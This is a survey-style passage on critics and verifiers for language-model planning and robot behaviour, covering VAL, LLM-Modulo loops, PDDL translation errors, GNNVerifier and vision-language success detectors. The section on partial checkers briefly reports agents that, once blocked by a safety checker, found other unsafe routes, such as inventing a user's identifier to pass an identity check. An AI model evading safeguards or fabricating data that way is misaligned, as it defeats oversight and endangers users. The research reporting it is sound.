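These results are useful for cleaning up data, but they don't support the claim that nearly all the plans were fixed. DeepSeek-R1 missed about a third of the errors, and further rounds didn't help. Even a judge that catches each error with 90 percent probability would miss at least one of three independent errors 27 percent of the time.

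The judges mostly had trouble with actions whose purpose depends on distant steps. They failed to notice when someone picked up an object long before using it. When someone set a table, a judge mistook placing the second plate for a needless repeat of placing the first. Human labels are also less certain than VAL's verdicts, and Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which actions are necessary is partly subjective.

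### Critics in agents that cannot undo an action

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., October 2026) again used exact checking, with 50 tasks from five domains. Language models read the tasks in English, and a hidden PDDL description determined whether each action was possible. In one part, a model wrote a complete plan. In the other, an agent acted one step at a time and could look at the current state at any time, but a single impossible action ended the task.

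One of the agents had a critic, a separate call to the same model that reviewed each action before the agent took it. The critic saw the same history as the agent and could not look at the state itself. The table gives the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each agent completed:

| Model | Agent without a critic | Agent with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 35.0 |
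| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 |

The critic never improved the result, though with 40 tasks the test could confirm only differences of 22.5 points or more. Impossible actions ended 66 percent of tasks with the critic and 67 percent without it, so the critic caught hardly any of the errors that ended tasks. Agents with the critic ran out of steps more often, in 15 percent of tasks rather than 0.6 percent, because each rejected action counted toward their step limit. Running with the critic also took 1.8 times as many tokens.

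The agents could have avoided many of these errors by checking the current state, but they did so before only about 7 percent of their actions. All four models did better when they wrote a complete plan in advance, and the best score was 77.5 percent. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents commit to one action after another based on beliefs they rarely check. A critic that reads the same history is likely to share those beliefs.

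Ten of the tasks had no solution. The models recognized this in only 32 of 360 attempts, and the agents with a critic never did. A critic that reviews single actions is unlikely to notice that a task is unsolvable, since every action can be possible even if no sequence of them reaches the goal.

The study provides less evidence about Self-Refine and Reflexion in their original forms, because it modified both. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues limited Self-Refine to formal matters such as misspelled names because earlier work had found self-critique of plans unreliable. Reflexion usually learns over several attempts, but here the agent had only one, and it wrote notes only after calls that the system couldn't interpret.

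They also left out reasoning models, which are trained on long written reasoning and already do some of what these methods add. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The household tests did include reasoning models, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but compared their judgments with human labels rather than with VAL's. Plans from stronger generators still need to be checked. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports models that compete with conventional planners, but still uses VAL to discard every plan that fails.

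## Combining language-model critics with exact checkers

Gemini approved some wrong plans even with the best checking prompt that Bohnet and colleagues tried. An exact checker such as VAL never approves a wrong plan if its description of the task is right, but it can't write a plan or detect that a trip would be exhausting. Combining the two could make up for both weaknesses.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

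Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed the best-known design of this kind. It works as follows:

1. A user describes the task. A language model may help fill in missing details.
2. The language model proposes a plan.
3. The system translates the plan into the form each critic needs, such as a timeline or a list of PDDL actions. A language model can do this too.
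4. The critics test the plan. A critic may only say "try again", or it may name one fault, list every fault or suggest a replacement for part of the plan.
5. A controller merges the objections into a new prompt. It can also add instructions that push the model toward a different kind of plan.
6. The loop repeats until the plan passes every test of correctness or the rounds run out.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested a simple case, a loop with VAL as the only critic, in which GPT-4 solved 88 of 100 Blocksworld tasks.

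An expert helps write the description of a domain once, and a user clarifies each task once, but neither reviews the draft plans. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that reviewing every draft would take people too long. They also warn of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. A person who keeps prompting a model until its plan is right may be supplying the answer.

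*Hard critics* test correctness, including preconditions, timing and resources, and should be programs or simulators. *Soft critics* judge style and preferences, and may be language models. Only the hard critics have to accept a plan before the system can return it. If they never wrongly accept a plan, every returned plan has all the properties they test, however unreliable the language model is. A soft critic that can only object to plans can't cause the system to return an incorrect one, but it can waste rounds by objecting to good ones.

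The division also reflects what researchers can measure. In the talk *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati pointed out that a program can grade a model's critique of a formal plan, but nobody has an exact standard for grading its critique of an essay. A soft critic's errors are less dangerous, but they are therefore also harder to count.

Kambhampati and colleagues concede that when a conventional planner can solve a task, using it can be orders of magnitude more efficient than using the LLM-Modulo loop. They intend the loop for tasks that don't fit a planner's formal language.

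### Planning a trip to Myrtle Beach

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop on TravelPlanner, a benchmark with a database of flights, restaurants and rooms. One request was for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400. GPT-4o-mini proposed a plan that included a room called "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute". The critics reported that the room required a longer stay and that the breakfast on day 3 was invalid or missing from the data. The controller sent the request, the plan and both criticisms back to the model.

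All the critics in this test were programs. The table continues the example with invented prices and adds a language model that judges convenience.

| Round | Plan | Programs | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original plan | Room needs a longer stay; breakfast invalid | Not asked |
| 2 | New room and breakfast: flights $620, room $440, everything else $400 | Total is $1,460, which is $60 too much | Not asked |
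| 3 | Cheaper meals, for a total of $1,310 | No objection | The flight home leaves at 5:40 a.m., after a late dinner |
| 4 | A later flight for $75 more, for a total of $1,385 | No objection | No objection |

The budget check would still have rejected the plan from round 2 if the language model had approved it. If the model had kept objecting until the rounds ran out, the controller could have returned the plan from round 3, which is correct but inconvenient.

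The room in the original plan also shows how little a correct verdict can cover. The Pratt Institute is in Brooklyn, New York, hundreds of miles from Myrtle Beach. The critics didn't object to the location, presumably because the database lists the room under Myrtle Beach, but a language model might well have noticed the discrepancy.

### Results in travel and scheduling

Gundawar and colleagues also used three sets of tasks from the Natural Plan benchmark: ordering visits to several cities, meeting friends around a city, and scheduling a meeting. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt and after up to ten rounds of the loop.

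| | TravelPlanner | City trips | Meeting friends | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 → 15.0 | 6.2 → 12.1 | 32.8 → 51.9 | 36.9 → 61.6 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 → 23.9 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 56.1 → 83.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 → 25.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 | 57.1 → 69.5 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

Every model improved on every set, but even the best one found no acceptable plan for three quarters of the TravelPlanner requests, all of which people can solve. On the hardest city trips, which have ten cities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 8 to only 15 correct plans out of 200. Good critics can't help much when the generator almost never produces a good plan. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

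Some of the gain came from allowing up to ten attempts, but the feedback mattered too. On the calendar tasks, GPT-4o-mini did consistently better when the feedback included the reasons for rejecting a schedule than when it included only the rejection. Giving the model just the first reason worked about as well as giving it all of them. Asking for several schedules in each round helped more, raising the model's score from 61.6 to 87.4 percent.

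On TravelPlanner, Gundawar and colleagues also had a program delete rejected options from the prompt. For example, if a room requires a stay of seven nights and the traveler is staying five, the program removes that room. This raised GPT-4o's score from 21.1 to 36.1 percent in a separate run, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 12.2 to 12.7.

The critics in these tests came from the benchmarks' grading code, so the results show how often a model can satisfy a given set of critics. They give little evidence of whether a developer writing critics for a new task would get them right.

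The benchmark code for the calendar tasks accepted only one answer per task, although some tasks had several correct ones, and Gundawar and colleagues had to fix it. In the friends task, the goal is to meet as many people as possible, but the critic they describe checks only that each planned meeting can happen. It would accept a plan to meet one friend even when it was possible to meet three.

Language models can help write such critics. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write some. They report that these critics worked as well as the originals after small repairs, such as fixes to syntax. But the tasks had clear rules and a ready-made database.

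### Errors in the formal description

In PDDL, `(on red blue)` means that red is on blue. Suppose a language model translates the goal of the three-block task and reverses both pairs, writing `(and (on blue red) (on yellow blue))`. The file has no syntax errors, and a planner can find a plan: unstack yellow from red, put it down, stack blue on red, and stack yellow on blue. VAL will accept this plan, but the hand will build the tower upside down.

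Other errors are easier to catch. If the model leaves out a bracket, VAL can't read the file. If it doesn't state that the blue block is on the table, the hand can't pick up the block, and the planner finds no solution. But an error that leaves the task readable and solvable triggers no warning.

Such errors seem to be common. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that 24.8 to 34.2 percent of models' translations into PDDL were correct in meaning on a benchmark called Planetarium. The lower figure is for GPT-4o without examples, and the higher is for the best specially trained model. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1 percent were valid PDDL, so about 71 percent were valid but described the wrong task. The survey warns that checking a plan against such a file gives false assurance.

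GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may do much better. But Planetarium is easy in one respect. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that it covers only three domains and supplies the rules of each, so the model only has to describe the objects, the starting state and the goal.

More recent figures mostly measure something weaker than whether the meaning is correct. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, had models write problem files in 13 domains. They trained the models on correct files, then let them revise each new file up to five times using error messages from a validator and a planner. The table compares the models before training with the trained models using this feedback.

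| Model | Files that a program could read | Readable files that a planner could solve | Overlap with the facts in the correct file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.3% → 84.9% | 9.7% → 80.7% | 52.9% → 82.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.1% → 82.7% | 24.8% → 78.9% | 61.5% → 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 84.6% → 90.2% | 32.4% → 58.3% | 34.1% → 57.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% → 79.0% | 37.5% → 37.6% | 39.9% → 31.5% |

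Training greatly helped three of the models. GPT-OSS, in the last row, ended up with the same share of solvable files but fewer correct facts, which shows that a file can be solvable without being faithful.

Repairing a file until a planner can solve it can hide errors. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a delivery task is unsolvable because the model left out a connection between two places, and the repair adds it. This is correct if the road exists, but if it doesn't, the repair hides an error that the planner would have reported.

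Some goals also have no correct translation into PDDL. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses 90 goals written by a company's employees, more than half by people who had never modeled anything in PDDL. By design, PDDL can't express 45 of them. If a model always writes a PDDL file, its files for those 45 will describe different goals from the ones the employees wrote.

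Measuring whether a generated file has the correct meaning is difficult, because it requires a correct file to compare with and a program that recognizes when two different files describe the same task. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) tests six sets of classical planning tasks, but such a program supports only some of their domains, including Blocksworld. For logistics and satellite tasks, the paper compares the files' structure instead. Outside benchmarks there is no correct file to compare with, so a person has to read what the model wrote.

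### Tasks that no checker fully covers

Bohnet and colleagues consider it "unrealistic for most planning tasks of interest" to assume that an exact checker is available. They mention planning holiday trips and meetings as tasks poorly suited to conventional planners.

Kambhampati's group used programs as critics for these tasks, though the benchmarks supplied the data and the code. They also reply more generally that no single checker has to cover everything. Checkers are easier to combine than planners because each can examine the same finished plan separately. They compare this to NASA, where each reviewer of a mission plan can at best certify "no objection" from their own point of view.

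*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes evidence for and against relying on partial checkers. One system, Agent-C, enforces rules about the order of an AI agent's actions and replaces forbidden actions with permitted ones. With it, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent and its task performance from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. In a different study, of customer-service tasks, a checker blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of the tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they often found another unsafe route, such as making up a user's identifier to get past an identity check.

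Partial checkers are useful, but they guarantee only the properties they test, not the whole plan. For example, a budget check takes a few lines of code and rejects every plan that costs too much. The remaining plans may still be unsafe, and generating plans repeatedly until one passes may produce a plan with a flaw that the checker doesn't test for.

The evidence for self-critique, Bohnet and colleagues' alternative, is also incomplete. All of their tasks had explicit rules that the critic could check, and self-critique remains untested on tasks without written rules, such as planning a holiday trip.

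### GNNVerifier: how the steps fit together

Some mistakes lie in the connections between steps. Suppose a plan creates a poster and a chart, then sends each image to the tool meant for the other. Each step sounds reasonable on its own. Both files are images, so a program that checks only file types won't catch the swap.

Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, trained a critic to detect such mistakes. Each step in the plans is a call to a software tool, and the critic treats a plan as a graph, with a point for each step and an arrow for each dependency. A *graph neural network* represents each step as a list of numbers based on the step's text and tool, then updates the list three times using the neighboring steps. It then gives the plan a score between 0 and 1, and estimates the risk that each step uses the wrong tool and the risk that a step is missing at each arrow.

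For training, a program damages correct plans by swapping a tool for a similar one, deleting steps or merging several into one. The tools in the damaged plan can still connect, which makes the damage harder to spot. The score that the network should learn to give is

$$y = e^{-c/\tau},$$

where $c$ is the total penalty for the damage and $\tau$ is a fixed positive number. An undamaged plan has $c = 0$ and gets a score of 1.

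When a new plan scores too low, a language model may replace tools at risky steps or insert steps at risky arrows, choosing from a short list. The system keeps the edited plan only if its score is higher. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's plans that exactly matched the reference plan, with one round of revision for each critic:

| Critic | AI pipelines | Media editing | Everyday services | UltraTool, a larger tool collection |
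|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 49.6 | 72.8 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o revising its own plan | 31.2 | 48.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 |
| Program that checks which tools can connect | 34.8 | 51.6 | 72.8 | 42.4 |
| GNNVerifier | 43.8 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 42.8 |

On three of the four sets, the program barely helped, probably because most of the wrong plans used tools that could connect. When Hao and colleagues replaced GNNVerifier's graph network with one that ignored neighboring steps, accuracy on AI pipelines fell to 33.0 percent, slightly lower than with no critic.

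Requiring an exact match probably makes GNNVerifier look better than it is. It learned from up to 3,000 reference plans in each set, including how often one tool follows another, while GPT-4o had no such training. Some of the gain may come from learning which of several workable plans the benchmark uses as its reference. Because GNNVerifier is a learned critic, its approval doesn't guarantee that a plan is correct, but a developer could run it after a program that checks the connections.

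### Training on VAL's verdict

An exact checker can also act before anyone uses the planner, by supplying the reward in training. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 40,000 tasks from ten domains. The model first learned to imitate plans from a conventional planner. It then wrote three plans for each task, and VAL's verdict determined the reward:

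| Plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid | +1 |
| Every action is possible, but the plan misses the goal | +0.1 |
| Syntax error or other failure | 0 |
| Contains an impossible action | −0.1 |

The training method compares each plan's reward with the average for the three plans. If they earn 1, 0.1 and −0.1, the average is 0.33, so training makes the first plan more likely and the other two less likely. Oddly, an unreadable plan earns more than a readable one with an impossible action. Starting from the original model didn't work because that model earned rewards too rarely.

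The reward version used a compact notation for plans, which made imitation harder, so the table includes imitation in both notations. It gives the percentage of valid plans on new tasks:

| Training | Ten training domains | Two other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, standard notation, three passes through the data | 82.9 | 0 |
| Imitation, compact notation, three passes | 72.2 | 0 |
| Imitation, compact notation, one pass, then one pass with VAL's reward | 78.1 | 0 |

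Within the training domains, VAL's reward made up for much of the harm from the compact notation, though unevenly. Compared with three passes of imitation in the same notation, it raised the score on Blocksworld from 4 to 92 percent but lowered the score on a parking domain from 62 to 14 percent. Training with the reward took fewer passes but more time overall, because each pass took about five times as long.

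None of the models produced a valid plan for any of the 500 tasks in the other two domains. Belcamino and colleagues found that the failed plans had correct syntax and that impossible actions were fairly rare. The plans mostly went in circles or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The study used one small model, trained once in each way, so larger models or more varied training might generalize better.

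Since VAL needs no reference plans, a developer could try to continue training in a new domain. But if nearly all of the model's plans there follow the rules but miss the goal, all three plans for a task will usually earn 0.1, and the model will learn nothing from comparing them.

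## Vision-language models as critics of robot plans and behavior

A checker such as VAL keeps an exact list of facts after every action, but a critic that watches a robot has to infer those facts from camera images. To tell whether a robot is holding the yellow block in a real version of Blocksworld, for example, the critic has to distinguish a gripper that has closed on the block from one that has closed just beside it, and the two can look almost the same.

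The critic also needs an image to judge. A camera can record the result after the robot acts, but before then another model has to predict it, and the critic judges that prediction, mistakes included. The system by Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues predicts results in words, which is enough to report that a skillet is hot but not to show that a gripper is a millimeter off.

### Success as a yes-or-no question

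To train or test a robot, researchers need to know which attempts succeeded, but a program that detects success often works for only one task and one camera position. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) instead showed video clips to Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and asked questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" Each clip was eight frames cut from a longer recording. People had marked the moment of success in each recording, so the researchers knew the right answer for every clip and could train the model on it.

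One test used a robot arm that inserts and removes gears of three sizes. The table compares a single Flamingo model with detectors that engineers tuned separately for each of the six tasks. The scores are *balanced accuracy*, the average of a detector's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50 percent.

| | Flamingo | Separate detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera | 82–96% | 97–99% |
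| Camera on the other side | 76–91% | 51–86% |
| Extra objects in view | 82–96% | 72–94% |

The figures in the first row are probably too high for both, because the test included the training episodes. The separate detectors did better in that row, but some were hardly better than guessing after the camera moved.

Flamingo could recognize a familiar result from a new angle, but it was much less reliable on new tasks. In a simulated house, it was trained on instructions such as arranging objects in an arc or a triangle, and the test included shapes, objects and actions it had never seen. Its balanced accuracy was 59.3 percent, compared with 49.9 percent for a detector built for that house and about 88 percent for people. On videos of people doing everyday chores, it reached 62 percent. Without training on the domain, it did about as well as guessing in both settings.

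### Planning in imagined video

A success detector needs a finished attempt. Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Video Language Planning*, instead judged actions before the robot took them. (Yuqing Du led the gear study and Yilun Du this one.) Their planner works as follows:

1. A vision-language model looks at the current image and the goal and proposes several next actions in words.
2. A video model imagines each action by generating several short videos that start from the current image.
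3. The vision-language model looks at the end of each video and estimates how many steps remain until the goal.
4. The planner keeps the video with the fewest remaining steps and continues from its last frame.

The researchers trained the model on recordings of successful runs to estimate how many steps were left after each frame, so nobody had to grade progress by hand. The planner builds two or more plans in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with a copy of the best.

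In the main tests, the robot had to push blocks around a board. For each simulated task, the table gives the percentage of 50 imagined plans that completed the task and the percentage of 50 attempts in which the robot then completed it.

| Task | Imagined, without the estimate | Imagined, with the estimate | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move all blocks to one area | 10 | 58 | 64 |
| Group blocks by color | 42 | 98 | 92 |
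| Put blocks in a line | 8 | 66 | 16 |

Some of the gain in the second column comes from extra computation, because the planner generated 16 videos at each step and used the estimate to choose among them. Generating a long plan took about half an hour. The last column isn't strictly comparable, since the robot used shorter plans and replanned as it went. Still, lining up blocks was evidently much easier in a generated video than with a real robot.

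Search also found errors in the video model's output that looked like progress. In some videos, a block jumped to its target position, or the last frame hid the part of the board that was still wrong. Du, Yang and colleagues therefore discarded any video that cut the estimated number of remaining steps by more than 50. A short push can't bring a task that much closer to completion, so a cut that large suggests the video shows something impossible. They chose the limit by looking at plans generated with different limits. This limit catches a block that jumps across the board, but probably not one that slides a little too far.

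### Faults in runs that reach the goal

A robot can do what it was told and still do it badly, for example by handing someone scissors with the points forward. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether vision-language models notice such faults. They collected 175 short videos of 51 household tasks, mostly filmed with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot gripper. Each of 114 test cases paired a video that reached the goal in an undesirable way with one that reached it properly. The January 2024 version of GPT-4V received up to 30 frames per video and listed anything it judged undesirable.

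On the bad videos, GPT-4V's comments covered 69 percent of the faults that people had listed (the recall), and 62 percent of its comments were valid (the precision). Its most common mistake by far was criticizing something that hadn't happened, with 116 such errors in 262 comments. Much more rarely, it misjudged whether an event mattered. For example, it objected that the robot had released the scissors above a table, where they might fall, although the person receiving them already had a firm grip.

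The good videos show why these figures don't make GPT-4V a usable judge by itself:

| | Bad videos with at least one objection | Good videos with no objection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V alone | 106 of 114 | 7 of 114 |
| GPT-4V, after people told it which events had not happened | 89 of 114 | 112 of 114 |

GPT-4V objected to nearly everything, so its objections barely indicated whether a video was good. A robot that kept revising its behavior until GPT-4V had no objections would almost never stop. After people corrected its perception errors, precision rose to 98 percent and recall fell to 63 percent, mostly because GPT-4V deleted the faulty comments instead of improving them. The corrections were perfect, so these results are an upper bound on what better vision could achieve.

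In another test, Guan and colleagues replaced each bad video with a written account of what happened. GPT-4 then found and explained the fault in 110 of 114 cases. The people who wrote the accounts had already picked out the events that mattered, which made the task easier. Even so, GPT-4 could evidently recognize that sauce shouldn't drip on a counter, and its main difficulty was detecting the drip in the video.

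GPT-4V did better at comparing videos. When one video was good and the other bad, it picked the good one in 96 percent of pairs. But when both were good or both were bad, it always reported a difference that wasn't there, describing one as perfect and the other as flawed.

The critic's comments were also of limited use for fixing faults. Only 69 percent of the comments that caught a real fault correctly identified both the event and its cause. In a trial with a real robot, the critic reported that sauce had dripped while the robot moved a spoon from a jar to a bowl. The language model controlling the robot then chose a different path for the spoon, when it should have let the spoon drip over the jar before moving it.

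### Choosing among predicted outcomes

Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, combined comparison with imagined video and trained the critic to see small differences. Their starting point is a robot *policy*, a model that turns camera images into movements. The policy is partly random, so it can propose many different movements for the same image. The robot then chooses among them:

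1. The policy proposes 100 short movements, and a program keeps five that differ strongly from one another.
2. A video model predicts what the camera will see at the end of each movement.
3. The critic compares the five final frames in all ten possible pairs. In each pair, the frame that shows more progress gets a vote.
4. The robot carries out the movement with the most votes, takes a new image and starts again.

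In symbols, with $x$ for the current image, $f$ for the video model and $v_i = f(a_i, x)$ for the predicted final frame of movement $a_i$, the robot executes

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a_i} \sum_{j \neq i} c(v_i, v_j),$$

where the critic's answer $c(v_i, v_j)$ is $+1$ if $v_j$ shows more progress than $v_i$ and $-1$ if it shows less. The sum is the number of comparisons a movement loses minus the number it wins. A movement that wins three of its four comparisons gets $1 - 3 = -2$, and one that wins all four gets $-4$, the lowest possible value.

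#### Training on matched successes and failures

The rule depends on a critic that can tell apart frames of the same scene a second or two into the future. On eight simulated kitchen tasks, general models could barely do this:

| Critic | Frame with more progress identified |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 49.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 54.7% |
| ProgressLM, a model trained to estimate progress | 61.0% |
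| ROVER, a method that prompts a model to divide a video into subtasks | 72.1% |
| Tuned critic, trained on successful runs only | 88.6% |
| Tuned critic, trained on successes and failures | 93.6% |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. ROVER and ProgressLM averaged 73 percent accuracy when the frames were more than seven seconds apart, but 56 percent when they were one to five seconds apart. The tuned critic's accuracy fell by only 2 percent on the closer frames.

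Sudhakar and colleagues made the tuned critic by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on two kinds of frame pairs. In the first kind, both frames come from one successful run, and the later frame counts as more progress. In the second, the frames come from the same moment in a successful run and a failed run, and the frame from the successful run counts as more progress. People or a simulator only have to label each finished run as a success or a failure.

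The success and the failure in each pair start from the same situation. Otherwise, the mug might stand on the left in most successes and on the right in most failures, and the critic could learn to prefer mugs on the left. When the starts match, the two runs differ mainly in what the robot did. In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend using failures filmed in similar scenes, so that a critic doesn't reward a video just because the right objects are in it. The pairing method still produces some bad labels, because the two runs look the same at the first moment and the run that later fails may be ahead for a while.

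A critic trained only on successes was 26 percent less accurate on test pairs containing one success and one failure. The overall scores, 88.6 and 93.6 percent, differ much less, presumably because most of the test pairs came from within successful runs. A critic trained only on successes may learn to treat an arm near the bowl as progress, even when the gripper is empty.

The comparison with Gemini 3 reflects the value of training on the task more than the difference between the two models. The tuned critic was trained on thousands of examples with the same robot, tasks and camera views, and Gemini was not. On six kitchen tasks outside its training, the tuned critic's accuracy fell to 74 percent, still well above ROVER's 53 and ProgressLM's 59.

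#### Gains on the robot

The researchers then used the critic on a real robot arm, with 50 trials for each task:

| Task | Policy alone | With the critic | With a critic trained only on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a cup on a block | 23 | 32 | – |
| Pick up a Lego brick | 11 | 16 | 12 |
| Put a Lego brick in a bowl, among other objects | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The paper reports an improvement of 11 percent, which is the average of gains of 18, 10 and 4 percentage points on three tasks. Total successes rose from 40 to 56, a relative increase of 40 percent. With 50 trials per task, chance could explain any one of the gains, although all three go in the same direction. In a fourth task, pushing a bowl onto a place mat, the overlap between the bowl's final and intended positions rose from 0.14 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The critic trained only on successes made almost no difference.

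For the real-robot tasks, people steered the arm to produce failures because that was easier than waiting for the policy to fail. These experiments therefore didn't fully test the idea that a critic should learn from the mistakes of the policy it supervises.

In simulation, the critic did train on the policy's own failures. Success over 18 kitchen tasks rose from 43.6 to 49.5 percent. The simulator supplied the final frames, so errors by the video model can't explain why the gain was small. Twelve tasks improved, some by a lot, such as closing a toaster oven, where success rose from 36 to 62 percent. Five got worse, including four of the five tasks that involved picking up an object and putting it elsewhere. One possible reason is that a single frame shows a moved door more clearly than a secure grip. Another is that choosing five very different movements out of 100 favors unusual ones, which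 may be worse than the policy's typical choice when the policy is already good.

Sudhakar and colleagues also calculated that a perfect critic, one that always picked the best of several complete runs, would raise the success rate of the kind of policy used on the real robot from 31 to 48 percent. In the other 52 percent of cases, none of the runs succeeded. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) proposes two separate tests for any such system, first of whether the candidates include a success and then of whether the scoring rule recognizes it.

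The video model also adds errors. It sometimes showed the gripper holding the Lego brick when the real gripper then missed it, and a critic that sees only the predicted video cannot detect the error. Its predictions were also about 12 percent less accurate in runs that failed. The model is slow, too. On eight data-center processors, it took about 25 seconds to predict five outcomes and about one more second to compare them, all to choose a movement that lasts less than two seconds.

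*Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) compared two critics on 420 simulated tasks, using the same training data and candidate movements. One judged each proposed movement directly, which is faster than predicting an image first. The other judged a compressed prediction of the situation the movement would lead to, and it chose better. The paper does not establish why, but a plausible explanation is that a model trained mostly on images interprets lists of joint angles poorly.

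### Checking each step against its expected result

A planner can also state in words what it expects to see, instead of imagining an image of it, and then look at the real result. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method. Most language-model agents choose one action, look at the result and call the model again. Planning several actions at once takes fewer calls, but the agent then keeps going after something has gone wrong.

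In the new method, the model writes up to five actions at a time and adds an expected result to each, except those meant for looking around. After each action with an expected result, a verifier compares that result with what the agent observes. The agent continues if they match; otherwise, it discards the remaining actions and makes a new plan.

In one household simulation, the agent planned to pick up a pear, go to the sofa and put the pear down there. It predicted that the robot would pick up a pear from the left counter, but the next image showed that the robot had picked up nothing. The verifier detected the mismatch, and the agent made a new plan. Without the check, the agent went to the sofa and tried to put down a pear it didn't have.

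On 300 such household tasks, averaged over two models, the results were as follows:

| | Average score, out of 100 | Cost in tokens, relative to one action at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 66.9 | 1.00 |
| Several actions, no check | 56.6 | 0.38 |
| Several actions, with the check | 67.8 | 0.71 |

With the check, the agent recovered everything it had lost by planning ahead, and it still used 29 percent fewer tokens than when it took one action at a time.

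To measure the verifier's accuracy, two graduate students labeled 300 pairs of an expectation and an image. Zhu and colleagues call a pair easy if the action failed, because nothing in the scene changed and the expected effect is plainly missing. They call a pair hard if the action succeeded, because the verifier has to identify what changed and check whether it matches the expectation. The verifier, Qwen3.6-Flash, was right on 202 of 232 easy pairs (87 percent) and 44 of 68 hard ones (65 percent).

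The precision and recall reported for the same pairs are consistent with these counts if every failed action was a mismatch and every successful action was a match. In that case, the verifier missed 13 percent of the failures and wrongly reported a mismatch for 35 percent of the successes. It was right in 82 percent of all cases, while a verifier that always reported a mismatch would have been right in 77 percent.

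The method works with such a mediocre verifier because most of its errors do little harm. A false alarm makes the agent replan once unnecessarily, and the agent may still notice a missed failure at the next step. But the check comes only after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent the harm from an action that can't be undone. The check also doesn't show that a plan is sensible. A robot that expects to wipe a table with a wet cloth will pass if it does so, even if there is a letter on the table.

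The same experiment also shows how much harder it is to judge images than text. In two other simulations, the environment described each result in a sentence, and a simple measure of sentence similarity caught every mismatch in 300 labeled pairs from each simulation. It raised no false alarms in one simulation, and in the other only 3.5 percent of the mismatches it reported were false.

### Motion, contact and unfamiliar robots

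Seeing a result helps a model most when success means that an object has visibly moved. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on whether they could tell if robot attempts had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Three quarters of the failures had happened by accident during normal operation, so they were often less obvious than staged ones. The models did well when they only had to see which object had moved, but they performed close to chance when success depended on contact, as with a peg that stops just short of its hole. On assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact, no model had a balanced accuracy above 60 percent. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77 percent across the sources.

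More reasoning didn't help, and wrong answers came with longer reasoning than right ones. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome helped, by a little over two points for the strongest model. This fits Guan and colleagues' results, in which the model judged well once it had the right facts. But cropping can't reveal a contact that the gripper hides from the camera.

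Visual critics can also be too strict. *OSCAR* (2026) uses a vision-language model to score robot videos generated by a world model, and first compares the critic's verdicts with people's on 100 real clips. The critic agreed with people on 78 clips. It accepted only 10 percent of the failures but rejected 34 percent of the successes. Before using such a critic, a developer has to measure which way it errs with the particular model, prompt and camera. *OSCAR*'s critic may also do worse on generated videos than on these real clips.

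Critics trained to judge robots' attempts at tasks work well on familiar robots but often fail on others. In *FailBench*, every detector that specialized in robot failures did worse than all the general models except the smallest, and the five that could be compared with the models they were built from did worse than those models. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a critic on about 52,600 recorded attempts, and it judged new attempts by a familiar type of robot with a balanced accuracy of 95.2 percent. With unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the model it was built from, so the training brought no benefit there.

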